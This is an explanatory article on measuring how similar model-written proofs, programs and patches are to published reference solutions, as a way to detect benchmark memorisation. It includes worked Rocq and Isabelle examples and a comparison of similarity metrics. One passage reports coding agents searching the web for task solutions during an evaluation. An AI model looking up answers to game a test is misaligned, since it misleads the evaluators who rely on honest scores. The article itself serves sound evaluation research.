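# Testing code and proof models for memorised reference solutions by measuring similarity

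## What the similarity test is meant to detect

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare language models. Many benchmarks of proofs and programs come from public human work, such as a theorem whose proof has been in an online repository for years, or a software bug and the change that fixed it. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the same websites, so the score alone does not show whether a model worked out a solution or recalled it. One way to find out is a similarity test, in which the evaluator compares the model's text with the human-written proof, program or patch published with the task (the *reference solution*). The evaluator takes low similarity as a sign that the model did not reproduce the reference solution from memory.

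When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported strong results on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and claimed that there was no contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that GPT-4 was later found to have solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Newer problems may be harder, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless the model was recalling memorised solutions.

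Most scores come without a revealing split of this kind. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), recent systems solve every problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematical problems. A very strong prover could achieve this, but so could a model that had memorised all the answers. Low scores are no easier to interpret. In *ASAD* (2026), a study of automated debugging, the best system repaired 32.5% of the bugs in Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java programs. *ASAD* argues that this is evidence against memorisation because a model retrieving stored solutions would repair nearly everything. This reasoning holds only if models memorise a benchmark whole or not at all. A model that had memorised a third of the repairs and could work out none of the others would score about the same.

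### Contamination, memorisation and the effect on the score

The suspicion that a model "has seen the answer" runs together three separate questions:

1. Contamination: was the reference solution in the training data? ("Data leakage" is another name for this.)
2. Memorisation: can the model reproduce the reference solution because it trained on that text?
3. Effect on the score: did reproducing the solution gain the model points that it would otherwise have missed?

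A task can be contaminated without the model having memorised its reference solution, and memorisation inflates the model's score only if the model would have failed without the memorised text. Suppose a task calls for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the six-line reference solution is in the model's training data. The task is contaminated, but if the file appeared only once among billions of others, the model may not have memorised any of it. If hundreds of tutorials copied the same six lines and the model can reproduce them down to the variable names, it has memorised the solution. But the function is easy, and the model could have written a working version without being trained on this one, so memorisation has not raised its score.

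Magar and Schwartz (2022) produced this separation in a controlled experiment in *Data Contamination*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test sentences from a classification benchmark, and held back a comparable set of test sentences. They measured memorisation as how much better the model filled in hidden labels for the included sentences than for the held-back ones. They measured exploitation as the same difference on the classification task itself, after further training. With 200 copies of the test data in the mix, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. In another run, with more Wikipedia text in the mix, memorisation was 15% and exploitation stayed below 1%.

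Magar and Schwartz also found that when the test sentences appeared early in training, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded measured memorisation. They conclude that their probe gives only a lower bound on memorisation, since a model can store a label in a form that helps with the task but that the probe does not detect. The models were small and the memorised items were labels, not proofs or programs, so the percentages do not carry over to code and proof models. Exploitation and measured memorisation can probably differ in those models too, so an evaluator who fails to elicit a memorised text has not shown that the score is uncontaminated.

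More recently, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how exposure to the answers affects scores on executable tasks. Singh built 2,048 small problems in Python and the database language SQL. Each problem offered four plausible values, only one of them correct, and nothing in the problem revealed which. For each model and language, Singh trained two add-on modules ("adapters"), giving each the answers to a different half of the problems, so that every problem had one score with exposure and one without. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the problems or changed the names and structures in them. Accuracy without exposure was at the 25% expected from guessing, because the answers could not be found by reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that exposure can raise a score, but not how much it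 raises scores on problems that a model could also solve by reasoning. The benefit also came from knowing a single value, which leaves no long stretch of copied text for a similarity test to find.

How well a similarity test detects a memorised solution also depends on the form in which the solution entered the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that go through the solutions, and the deliberate inclusion of test items to improve a ranking. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds that verbatim copies, paraphrases and later discussions of a benchmark all inflate scores, by different mechanisms and to different degrees. A similarity test is best suited to detecting verbatim copies. A model that learned the idea of a proof from a blog post could write the proof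 in entirely different words, and the test could miss it.

### Proof assistants, scripts and tactics

Machine-checked proofs are useful for studying the problem because there are many published solutions and little dispute about whether a new one is correct. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people state theorems in a formal language and write proofs that the program checks. The best-known ones include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Mathematicians use them, and so do engineers who want to prove that software meets its specification. Engineers used Isabelle to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel and Rocq to verify the CompCert C compiler. CoqGym, a collection for training and testing automatic provers, contains about 71,000 human-written Rocq proofs from 123 projects.

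The user seldom writes out every logical inference. Instead the user gives a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which tells the assistant how to transform or close the current *goal*, the statement that still needs proof. The text of the whole series is the *proof script*. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, explain the process with a textbook theorem, that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged. A compact version in Rocq looks like this:

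```
Lemma plus_zero : forall k : nat, k + 0 = k.
Proof.
  induction k.
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IHk. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The theorem needs a proof because Rocq defines addition by recursion on the left-hand number, so `0 + k` reduces to `k` at once but `k + 0` does not. The tactic `induction k` splits the goal into two. The first is `0 + 0 = 0`, which `reflexivity` closes because both sides compute to the same value. The second concerns the successor of `k`, written `S k`, and Rocq supplies the assumption `IHk` that the theorem holds for `k`. The tactic `simpl` turns `S k + 0` into `S (k + 0)`, and `rewrite IHk` replaces `k + 0` with `k`, which makes the two sides identical. At `Qed`, Rocq checks the complete proof that the tactics have built.

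Other scripts also prove the lemma, such as the single line `induction k; simpl; congruence.`, which simplifies both cases and then applies a tactic for reasoning about equalities. Rocq accepts either script, and it would accept the longer one whether a student had worked it out or memorised the textbook page.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that tactics guide the construction of a formal object, the proof term, and that a small trusted part of Rocq called the *kernel* verifies that this object proves the stated theorem. The kernel's result depends on the theorem and the proof term, not on where the script came from or on any other proof of the same theorem.

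In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress that Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem its writer had in mind. Their audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants found 398 mechanically certified defects, including theorems that are false and theorems that hold only because their assumptions contradict one another. A benchmark can therefore award a point for a valid proof of the wrong statement, and it can also award one for a valid proof that the model copied.

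Tu and colleagues acknowledge that every proof their system, AutoRocq, reports can be trusted because the kernel rejects mistakes, but that its results on CoqGym may be inflated because those proofs are public. They therefore also tested it on statements that they had extracted from programs and that had no published proofs. AutoRocq proved 48.0% of the CoqGym lemmas and 30.9% of the new ones. Leakage could explain this drop, but so could the difficulty of the new lemmas, which Tu and colleagues regard as harder. Comparing texts is attractive because it might provide evidence about an individual proof. Accepted proofs of the same theorem can differ a great deal. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 29-step generated proof of an seL4 theorem whose human proof is a single tactic line.

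### Functions and patches

Programming benchmarks have the same structure with a weaker check. In a function-writing task, such as those in the HumanEval benchmark, the model writes code from a short description, and the evaluator runs unit tests that compare the function's results with expected ones. In a repair task, the model receives a code repository with a fault in it and produces a *patch*, a set of added and removed lines. The evaluator then uses the project's test suite to check the repair. A *passing output* is any generated solution that the proof checker or the test suite accepts. Tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down, so a passing program may still be wrong, whereas an accepted proof does prove its formal statement. Neither the tests nor the proof checker's kernel shows where a solution came from.

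### Comparing outputs and comparing corpora

An evaluator can look for a memorised solution by searching the model's training data for the reference solution or by comparing the reference with the model's output. The search, called *corpus comparison*, provides direct evidence about contamination. Developers do most of these searches because they hold the data.

*daVinci-Prover* (2026), the report on a Lean proving system, describes one such search. Its developers stripped comments and proofs from the Lean theorems in their training data, replaced each theorem's name with a neutral one, and looked for exact matches with benchmark statements. They confirmed a match automatically only if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short generic statements can match by chance. Since the proofs were removed before matching, this search finds contaminated tasks but not contaminated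 solutions. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a check on the solutions themselves, which catches reference proofs republished with the names changed. It removes variable names and constants from training and benchmark proofs, reduces each proof to its skeleton of tactics, and flags training proofs whose skeleton nearly matches that of a benchmark proof.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found adequate information about the overlap between training and test data for nine. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own analysis. The situation had not improved much a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has 100 criteria, including whether a developer measures and discloses this overlap and whether any third party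 has direct access to the training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which summarises the results for 13 companies, describes training data as still opaque. Open weights only partly help, because a downloaded model lets an outsider generate as many outputs as needed but does not come with a searchable copy of its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release models that anyone can download, and all three finished in the lower half of the ranking.

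*Output comparison* needs only the generated solution and the reference. The evaluator can get the generated solution from a closed model through its ordinary paid interface, so the method is common for such models. Bayazıt and colleagues, for example, checked which of their models' accepted proofs were identical to the published originals. However, the method records only what a model wrote on one occasion, and a model that can recite the reference may still write something else. Zhang and colleagues point out a related weakness in methods that probe a model from outside, which is that a developer could train the model not to reveal its training data.

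Evaluators treat high similarity between a model's output and the reference solution as a sign of recall, and low similarity as a sign of independent work. The same inference is used outside proofs and code. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had models fill in missing passages of public texts and scored 1,279,880 responses with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. Fewer than 0.15% exceeded a similarity of 0.8, and the paper cites the generally low overlap as evidence that the models were not reproducing memorised content.

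Treating high similarity as evidence of recall assumes that two people, or a person and a model, working separately would not have written much the same thing. This is false for the lemma about adding zero, since any beginner would try induction followed by simplification. Similarity is therefore evidence of recall only where it exceeds what separate work would produce. The same idea underlies *counterfactual memorisation*, the difference in how often a model reproduces a text when trained with it and when trained without it. Treating low similarity as evidence of independent work assumes that a model drawing on a memorised solution would leave recognisable wording behind. Changed names, reordered steps or a single remembered value, as in Singh's tasks, would each weaken that assumption to a degree that depends on which features of the two texts the evaluator compares.

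## Preparing the texts and computing edit and overlap similarity

To compare a generated solution with its reference, an evaluator has to decide which outputs to include, what to strip from the texts, what unit to count in and which formula to apply. Depending on these decisions, the same two texts can score below 0.5 or above 0.9. An invented pair of Isabelle scripts will serve as the example. This is the reference:

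```
apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)
apply wp
done
```

And this is the model's output:

```
apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs)
done
```

The names come from a theorem, reproduced by He and colleagues, about `cap_swap`, an seL4 kernel operation that exchanges two stored access rights. The first line of each script unfolds the operation's definition. The tactic `wp` then works backwards through it to find the conditions under which the desired result holds, and `done` ends the script. The output differs only in giving `wp` an extra lemma, `set_cap_valid_objs`. The example assumes that Isabelle accepts both scripts.

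### Choosing which outputs to compare

To check whether copying earned a model any credit, evaluators compare its passing outputs with the reference solutions. For the coding-agent benchmark *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran each task three times and compared every passing patch with the reference patch.

Failing outputs matter if the question is whether the model memorised the solution at all. For example, if a library's developers rename a lemma after publishing a proof that uses it, a model that recites the published proof word for word will fail, and a check restricted to passing outputs will miss the recall. But it is best to report passing and failing outputs separately, because correct solutions to a task probably resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, even without memorisation.

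The number of samples drawn per prompt also affects the similarity score. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding, in which the model always emits the most probable next token, so each prompt gave a single repeatable output. Because a memorised solution may appear in only some samples, an evaluator can also draw many and keep the highest similarity. This detects more recall, but the highest of fifty scores will usually exceed a single score even for a model that never trained on the reference. Comparisons between models, or with a baseline, therefore have to use the same number of samples on both sides.

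Some systems assemble a solution by search instead of generating it in a single pass. The prover that He and colleagues built asked a fine-tuned model for 128 candidate next steps at each proof state and expanded the most promising states. It also repaired steps that Isabelle rejected. One kind of repair replaced the name of a nonexistent lemma with the most similarly spelled names available, which could correct a partly memorised name and raise the similarity score. If the search failed, the system called Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic provers. In one published example, a ten-step proof that a relation is symmetric, the model proposed the first two steps and Sledgehammer supplied the other eight. A low similarity score for that script mostly reflects how Sledgehammer writes proofs. The evaluator should record which component wrote each step and score the model's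 own steps separately.

### Ruling out other sources of copied text

High similarity is evidence of memorisation only if the model had no other access to the text, and the prompt may contain some of it. For 64% of their refactoring tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues specified the interface that the new code had to expose, and any correct patch will repeat the names in that interface. One test in *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, deliberately gave models the beginning of a proof and asked them to continue. It compared each response only with the rest of the proof, so the supplied opening could not count as a match.

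Neighbouring proofs in the prompt can also make an output resemble the reference. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) describes an experiment that showed each model only the source file up to the selected theorem. This hides the theorem's own proof, but if two selected theorems come from the same file, the prompt for the later one can contain the reference proof of the earlier one. The researchers replaced every affected theorem and audited the final prompts. Neighbouring lemmas that have nearly the same proof are harder to deal with, and they are common. He and colleagues note that similar proof patterns recur throughout seL4, so a model could copy the proof above, change one name and come close to the reference without having memorised it. A simple check is to compare the output with the prompt as well. If the output is closer to a neighbouring proof than to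 the reference, the model more likely copied from the prompt.

Many systems also search a library for similar proofs and add them to the prompt. When He and colleagues added steps from the human-written training proofs to the prompt of an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model, its success rate on 200 theorems rose from 12.5% to 33.0%. *ProofEvolve* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to check its retrieved examples for leaks. The judge flags an example if its theorem is the test theorem with the variables or constants changed, or if its proof could be copied to prove the test theorem. It accepts examples that use the same technique on a different problem. The base model wrote the proofs in the retrieval library, so the prompt contains no human proofs unless the model reproduced one from memory.

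Coding agents can find solutions in the repository or on the web. A repository's version history may contain the change the task asks for, so Raghavendra and colleagues deleted the history and started a new one. Their setup required internet access, so they also searched the agents' logs for attempts to look up a solution. In 4 of 210 trials, two models had searched a site that hosts raw source files, and all four trials failed. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole programs from a written specification in an empty workspace, with network access disabled throughout. This design is safer, because checking logs works only if the evaluator recognises every kind of look-up.

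### Normalising the texts

*Normalisation* removes differences that the evaluator does not want to count. Meeus and colleagues cite a classification of code copies that works well as a scale for these differences. Type I copies differ only in whitespace and comments, so stripping those makes them identical. Type II copies also have different names, which need to be replaced as well. Type III copies have changed statements and need a measure that gives partial credit. Type IV copies do the same thing with different syntax, and no comparison of text reliably detects them. Textual similarity missed over 90% of the functions that Meeus and colleagues flagged by running the code.

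Even exact match, the simplest measure, depends on normalisation. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that 93.55% of 341 generated seL4 proofs differ from the human-written ones, so the other 22 match. A proof with one extra line break would count as different unless the evaluator normalises whitespace first.

Removing comments is usually harmless, but it can hide a copied solution whose lines have been commented out. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found such a copy when they searched training data for reference solutions. Most of its lines were commented out, and it scored 91 out of 100 on character-level similarity to the reference but 0 on Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax. Different names can instead lower the character score. Two short functions with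 the same structure, `test_distinct` and `is_simple`, scored 79 on characters and 93 on syntax. Riddell and colleagues kept the higher of the two scores for each program.

Replacing local names in a program loses little because they are mostly arbitrary, but a lemma's name often carries most of the content of a proof step. On the theorems that He and colleagues' system failed to prove, 60.1% of the errors came from steps citing a fact that did not exist in that context, which suggests that finding the right lemma is a large part of proving a theorem. If an evaluator replaces every lemma name in the example with the same placeholder, the extra lemma `set_cap_valid_objs` becomes indistinguishable from `cap_swap_def`, and the two scripts contain the same set of words. It is better to keep the names of library lemmas and replace only the variables that the script itself introduces, numbering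 them in order of appearance so that different variables stay different.

Patches need one more step because the usual format surrounds each change with a few unchanged lines from the repository, so two patches to the same place share those lines automatically. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this for one of their two measures by keeping only the added lines, but used the raw patch text for the other. Their two scores therefore differ in how the text was prepared as well as in formula.

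### Choosing the unit

The evaluator can count characters, tokens, tactics or lines. A *token* is a word or symbol of the programming or proof language. Without punctuation, the reference has seven tokens (`apply`, `simp`, `add`, `cap_swap_def`, `apply`, `wp`, `done`) and the output has eight. With punctuation, the counts are 10 and 13. If the tokeniser ignores punctuation but splits names at underscores, they are 9 and 13, because the output's extra lemma name becomes four tokens. A language model's tokeniser would probably split the scripts differently again.

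A small change counts for more when the units compared are larger. If the units are whole lines, the added lemma makes the second line count as completely different. Each line in the example contains one tactic, but Isabelle users often combine several on one line, so comparing by tactic requires a parser. An evaluator can also ignore the arguments and compare only the tactic names, as *Pythagoras-Prover* does when searching for proof skeletons. Both scripts then become `simp`, `wp`, `done` and are identical.

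### Edit distance and edit similarity

The *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Call the sequences *a* and *b*, with lengths *m* and *n*, and let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* elements of *a* and the first *j* elements of *b*. Then:

```
D(i, 0) = i
D(0, j) = j
D(i, j) = min( D(i-1, j) + 1,               delete a_i
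               D(i, j-1) + 1,               insert b_j
               D(i-1, j-1) + [a_i ≠ b_j] )  keep or substitute
```

The bracket is 0 if the two elements are equal and 1 if they differ. A program fills in the table row by row and reads the distance from the last cell, *D(m, n)*. In the example, the first six tokens match, so *D(6, 6)* is 0. Inserting `set_cap_valid_objs` adds 1 to the distance, so *D(6, 7)* is 1. The last tokens are both `done`, so *D(7, 8)* is also 1.

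*Edit similarity* is one minus this distance divided by a length, but authors use different lengths:

- Dividing by the longer length gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings, does this by default.
- Dividing by the summed lengths gives 1 − 1/15 = 0.933.
- Dividing by the length of the reference, as Meeus and colleagues do, gives 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. This version can fall below zero if the output is much longer than the reference.

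Dividing by the summed lengths works best with a distance that counts only insertions and deletions, so that a substitution takes two operations. RapidFuzz calls this the Indel distance. Two texts with nothing in common then have a distance equal to their summed lengths and a similarity of 0. With the ordinary Levenshtein distance, two such texts of equal length would have a similarity of 0.5, because each substitution counts as one operation and the distance is only half the summed lengths.

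A function's name does not always show which version of similarity it calculates. The `ratio` function in RapidFuzz's Levenshtein module returns the normalised Indel similarity. In the documentation's example, "lewenstein" and "levenshtein" are one substitution and one insertion apart, so the Levenshtein distance is 2 and the Indel distance is 3. Edit similarity by the longer length is therefore 0.818, whereas `ratio` gives 0.857. Riddell and colleagues used RapidFuzz to compute their score, which they describe as the Levenshtein distance normalised by the lengths of both strings. They probably used the Indel version, because their scores run from 0 to 100, as do those of the library's `fuzz.ratio`.

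*Zyda* (2024), which describes a large training dataset, defines edit similarity as the edit distance divided by the length of the longer document. Using this formula as written would reverse the results, because identical documents would score 0. In the rest of the description, high values indicate duplication, so the definition probably omits "one minus" by mistake.

### The matching-blocks ratio

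Many evaluators use Python's standard *difflib* module. It finds the longest unbroken run of elements that the two sequences share, then repeats the search in the pieces to the left and right of that run. If *M* is the total number of matched elements, the ratio is 2*M*/(*m* + *n*). In the example, the longest run is the first six tokens, and the search to its right finds `done`, so *M* is 7 and the ratio is 14/15, or 0.933.

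Taking the longest run first does not always produce the best alignment. Suppose a reference uses the tactics `simp`, `auto`, `wp`, `blast` and `force`, in that order, and an output uses `wp`, `clarsimp`, `blast`, `clarsimp`, `force`, `simp` and `auto`. The longest shared run is `simp`, `auto`. It is at the start of the reference and the end of the output, so nothing can be matched before or after it, and the ratio is 4/12, or 0.333. Aligning `wp`, `blast` and `force` instead would match three elements and give 0.5.

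The order of the two inputs can also change the result. If several matching runs tie for longest, `difflib` takes the one that starts earliest in the first sequence. Comparing the letters of "tide" with those of "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5.

By default, `difflib` also ignores some common elements in long texts. If the second sequence has at least 200 elements, it treats any element that makes up more than 1% of that sequence as junk and leaves it out of the search for matching runs. Python's documentation warns that this can produce pathological results and suggests considering turning it off. The effect can be large in a comparison by characters, because almost every common letter passes the 1% mark. The reference patches for Raghavendra and colleagues' refactoring tasks range from 35 to 2,073 changed lines, long enough to trigger the rule in most character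 comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues do not state whether they turned it off.

### Longest common subsequence and ROUGE-L

A *common subsequence* is a sequence of elements that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with gaps. Let *L* be the length of the longest one. ROUGE-L, a measure from automatic summarisation research, divides *L* by the reference length to get recall and by the output length to get precision. In the example, all seven reference tokens appear in order in the output, so recall is 7/7 = 1 and precision is 7/8 = 0.875. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts. Here it is 14/15, or about 0.933.

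The ratio 2*L*/(*m* + *n*) equals the normalised Indel similarity. Turning one text into the other with only insertions and deletions requires deleting or inserting every element outside the longest common subsequence. That takes *m* + *n* − 2*L* operations, and one minus this distance over the summed lengths gives 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). The `difflib` ratio replaces *L* with *M*, which can never exceed *L*. *Interactive Duplicate Search in Software Documentation* (2019) defines its distance by the longest common subsequence but computes it with `difflib`, so for some pairs of texts the reported distance will be larger than the defined one.

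*FormalTCS* used ROUGE-L on tokens because wording that nearly matches the source is a more specific sign of memorisation than an answer with the same meaning. The average score was below 9.6% for both models it tested.

### Jaccard similarity and containment

*Jaccard similarity* depends only on which elements appear in each text. It is the number of distinct elements that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. In the example, `apply` occurs twice in each script but counts once, so the reference has six distinct tokens and the output has seven. They share six, and their union has seven, so the similarity is 6/7, or 0.857. For whole lines, the similarity is 0.5, because the scripts share two of four distinct lines.

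An evaluator can recover some of the order by comparing *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive elements. The reference has six pairs of adjacent tokens and the output has seven. Five pairs appear in both, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/8, or 0.625. For runs of three, it is 4/7, or 0.571. Longer runs match by chance less often, but a single changed token breaks more of them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used runs of seven characters to look for duplicates and benchmark samples in training data. It notes that a short question inside a much longer document can have a low Jaccard similarity because the rest of the document enlarges the union. If a model recites a ten-line reference function inside a file of 500 distinct lines, the Jaccard similarity on lines is only 10/500, or 0.02. *Containment* solves this by dividing the number of shared elements by the size of one of the two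 sets. Dividing by the number of lines in the reference gives 10/10, or 1.

An overlap score depends on which text's elements are in the denominator. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the generated programs usually had far fewer lines than the reference repositories. If a small program were copied entirely from a large repository, all of the program's elements would match but only a small share of the repository's would. The evaluator should therefore state which denominator the score uses, and preferably report the score both ways.

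The following table gives the main scores for the example. The character columns include spaces, punctuation and line breaks.

| Measure | Characters | Tokens | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity, longer length | 0.677 | 0.875 | 0.667 |
| Edit similarity, reference length | 0.523 | 0.857 | 0.667 |
| `difflib` ratio | 0.807 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.807 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.477 (runs of seven) | 0.857 | 0.500 |
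| Share of the reference found in the output | 0.816 (runs of seven) | 1.000 | 0.667 |

### Order, renaming and boilerplate

Edit and overlap measures can disagree completely. Suppose a reference file has four distinct functions and the model outputs the same four in reverse order. With whole functions as the unit, Jaccard similarity is 1 because the sets are identical. The Levenshtein distance is 4, so edit similarity, normalised by the longer length, is 0. ROUGE-L and `difflib` can each match only one function, so both give 0.25. An evaluator who reported only edit similarity would conclude that the model had copied nothing. Jaccard similarity can instead overstate copying, because it also gives 1 to two scripts that use the same set of tactics, even if the order is unrelated or one script uses a tactic ten times as often as the other.

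Renaming a variable throughout a proof lowers both edit and overlap similarity, even though the proof stays the same. The script `intros k; induction k; simpl; congruence` has six tokens. Changing `k` to `n` takes two substitutions, so edit similarity drops from 1 to 0.667. The two versions share four of six distinct tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is also 0.667. With these scores, a memorised script with one renamed variable would appear to be a third original.

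Shared boilerplate raises both. Compare the reference with an unrelated script:

```
apply (rule ext)
apply auto
done
```

The two scripts share no method or lemma, yet their edit similarity on tokens is 0.429 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.222, only because both contain `apply` and `done`. Without those words, both scores are 0. Removing them from the original pair lowers edit similarity from 0.875 to 0.8, a fairer measure of what those scripts share. Import statements, licence notices and closing brackets inflate similarity between programs in the same way.

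Since edit and overlap measures have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use one of each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) counted two documents as near-duplicates only if their Jaccard similarity and their edit similarity both exceeded 0.8. Requiring both reduces false positives, which is useful when duplicates will be deleted. An evaluator looking for memorised solutions has more reason to examine any output that scores high on either measure.

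### What to report

He and colleagues cite the original papers on Levenshtein distance and Jaccard similarity for the two measures in their check. They do not give the unit or the denominator, and the table above shows how far apart those choices can put two correct calculations. For others to reproduce a score, the evaluator needs to state:

- which outputs the comparison covers, how many samples the model produced for each task and with what settings, and whether search or other tools wrote any of the text;
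- what the model could read, including neighbouring proofs, retrieved examples, repository history and the web;
- which version of the reference solution the comparison uses, and what happens if a task has several;
- every normalisation step in order, and the unit, with the tokeniser's treatment of punctuation and underscores;
- the full formula, including the cost of a substitution, the denominator, the length of any n-grams and the direction of any containment score;
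- for library functions, the name and version, and for `difflib` also the order of the inputs and the junk setting;
- the distribution of scores as well as the average. If 5% of outputs are exact copies and the rest score 0.3, the average is only 0.335.

Publishing the comparison script is better still, ideally with a small test pair and its expected scores. A complete description of the 0.875 score in the example above would be "Levenshtein similarity on tokens, with punctuation removed, names kept and each edit counted as 1, normalised by the longer length".

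## Handling very short outputs

The two scripts in the worked example had seven and eight tokens, too few for any similarity score to show where they came from. A short task may have only a handful of correct answers, some of them conventional, so people working separately will often write the same one. This problem affects the published checks on formal proofs, which cover one- and two-line seL4 proofs and Rocq proofs identical to the originals.

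### How often short solutions match by chance

Rocq accepts several one-line proofs that adding zero leaves a number unchanged. The last of the three below uses `lia`, a tactic for linear arithmetic.

```
induction k; simpl; congruence.
induction k; simpl; auto.
intros k; lia.
```

Suppose a short proof can be written in three ways, which solvers who have never seen a published proof choose with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the reference was chosen with the same probabilities, an output would match it exactly with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, without any memorisation. For a longer proof that takes five independent choices of this kind, the probability falls to 0.38⁵, or about 0.008.

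Chance matches become rarer with length in real code too. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) measured how much of each of 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java could be assembled from pieces of the others. It counted a token as redundant if it lay inside a run of tokens of a given length that also appeared elsewhere in the collection, ignoring duplicate files and files with the same name. The table gives the median share of redundant tokens per project, as a range over the three languages.

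| Length of the run | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 0–2% | 2–5% |

These are not the probabilities that an output matches its reference. A run could match anywhere in about 420 million lines of code, which makes a match more likely, but the projects had different purposes, which makes a match less likely than between two solutions to the same task. The table is more useful for showing how normalisation changes the length an evaluator needs. A shared run of 20 tokens is unusual when names are kept, but when names are replaced, a run must reach somewhere between 35 and 77 tokens to be equally unusual. An evaluator who replaces names to catch renamed copies therefore needs longer texts to rule out coincidence.

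### How much evidence a match provides

The strength of a match as evidence of memorisation depends on how much more probable the match is under recall than under independent work. Suppose a model reciting a memorised proof reproduces each choice with probability 0.95, while an independent solver matches it with probability 0.38. Each match then favours memorisation by 0.95/0.38, or 2.5 to 1. This quotient is the *likelihood ratio*. If the choices are independent, the ratios multiply, so five matches favour memorisation by 2.5⁵, or about 98 to 1.

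The evaluator uses the ratio to decide how far to revise an earlier estimate. If one reference solution in ten is memorised, the odds of memorisation before the comparison are 1 to 9. One match raises them to 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%, and five matches raise them to 98 to 9, or about 92%.

The figure of 0.38 is an average over all the proofs that the reference might have used. Once the evaluator knows which proof it used, the relevant probability is that of an independent solver choosing the same one. If the reference uses the most popular of the three proofs, a match favours memorisation by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. If it uses the least popular, the ratio is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75 to 1. Over five such choices, the ratio is about 25 to 1 if the reference always takes the most popular option and about 2,400 to 1 if it always takes the least popular, so two proofs of the same length can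 provide very different amounts of evidence.

A mismatch is also evidence. An independent solver fails to match with probability 0.62 and a reciting model with probability 0.05, so under these assumptions a single mismatch favours independent work by about 12 to 1. This ratio depends almost entirely on the assumption that recall is nearly perfect. If a model that had memorised the proof reproduced each choice with probability only 0.7, the same mismatch would favour independent work by about 2 to 1. Low similarity on a short task is therefore good evidence against word-for-word recitation but weak evidence against looser recall.

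All the five-choice figures assume that the choices are independent, so agreeing on four choices makes two solvers no more likely to agree on the fifth. Choices in proofs often aren't independent. Everyone who begins with `induction k` faces the same two subgoals and has few sensible ways to close them. Suppose that solvers who have agreed so far agree on the next choice with probability 0.8. They then agree on all five with probability 0.38 × 0.8⁴, or 0.156. A reciting model still matches all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the evidence for memorisation falls from 98:1 to about 5:1.

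Shared habits can also make matches on different tasks dependent. If a model learned Rocq from the same textbooks as the reference author, both may prefer `auto` to `congruence` wherever either works. Twenty matches on twenty lemmas could then reflect one common habit, and multiplying the twenty ratios would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Coarse scores and misleading averages

Short texts also allow only a few possible scores. If the output and the reference each have three tactics, their edit similarity can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. A fixed threshold can therefore be stricter for short texts than for long ones. Suppose an evaluator flags every output with an edit similarity above 0.8. If both texts have five tokens, a single substitution lowers the score to 0.8, so only an identical output is flagged. If both have 100 tokens, the output can differ by 19 substitutions and still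 be flagged.

Boilerplate also makes up more of a short text, so words such as `apply` and `done` raise the scores of short scripts the most.

A benchmark's mean similarity depends on the proportion of short tasks it contains. Suppose a model with no memorised solutions averages 0.8 on short tasks and 0.3 on long ones. On a benchmark with 20% short tasks, its mean is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. With 60% short tasks, the mean rises to 0.60, although the model's averages on short and long tasks are unchanged.

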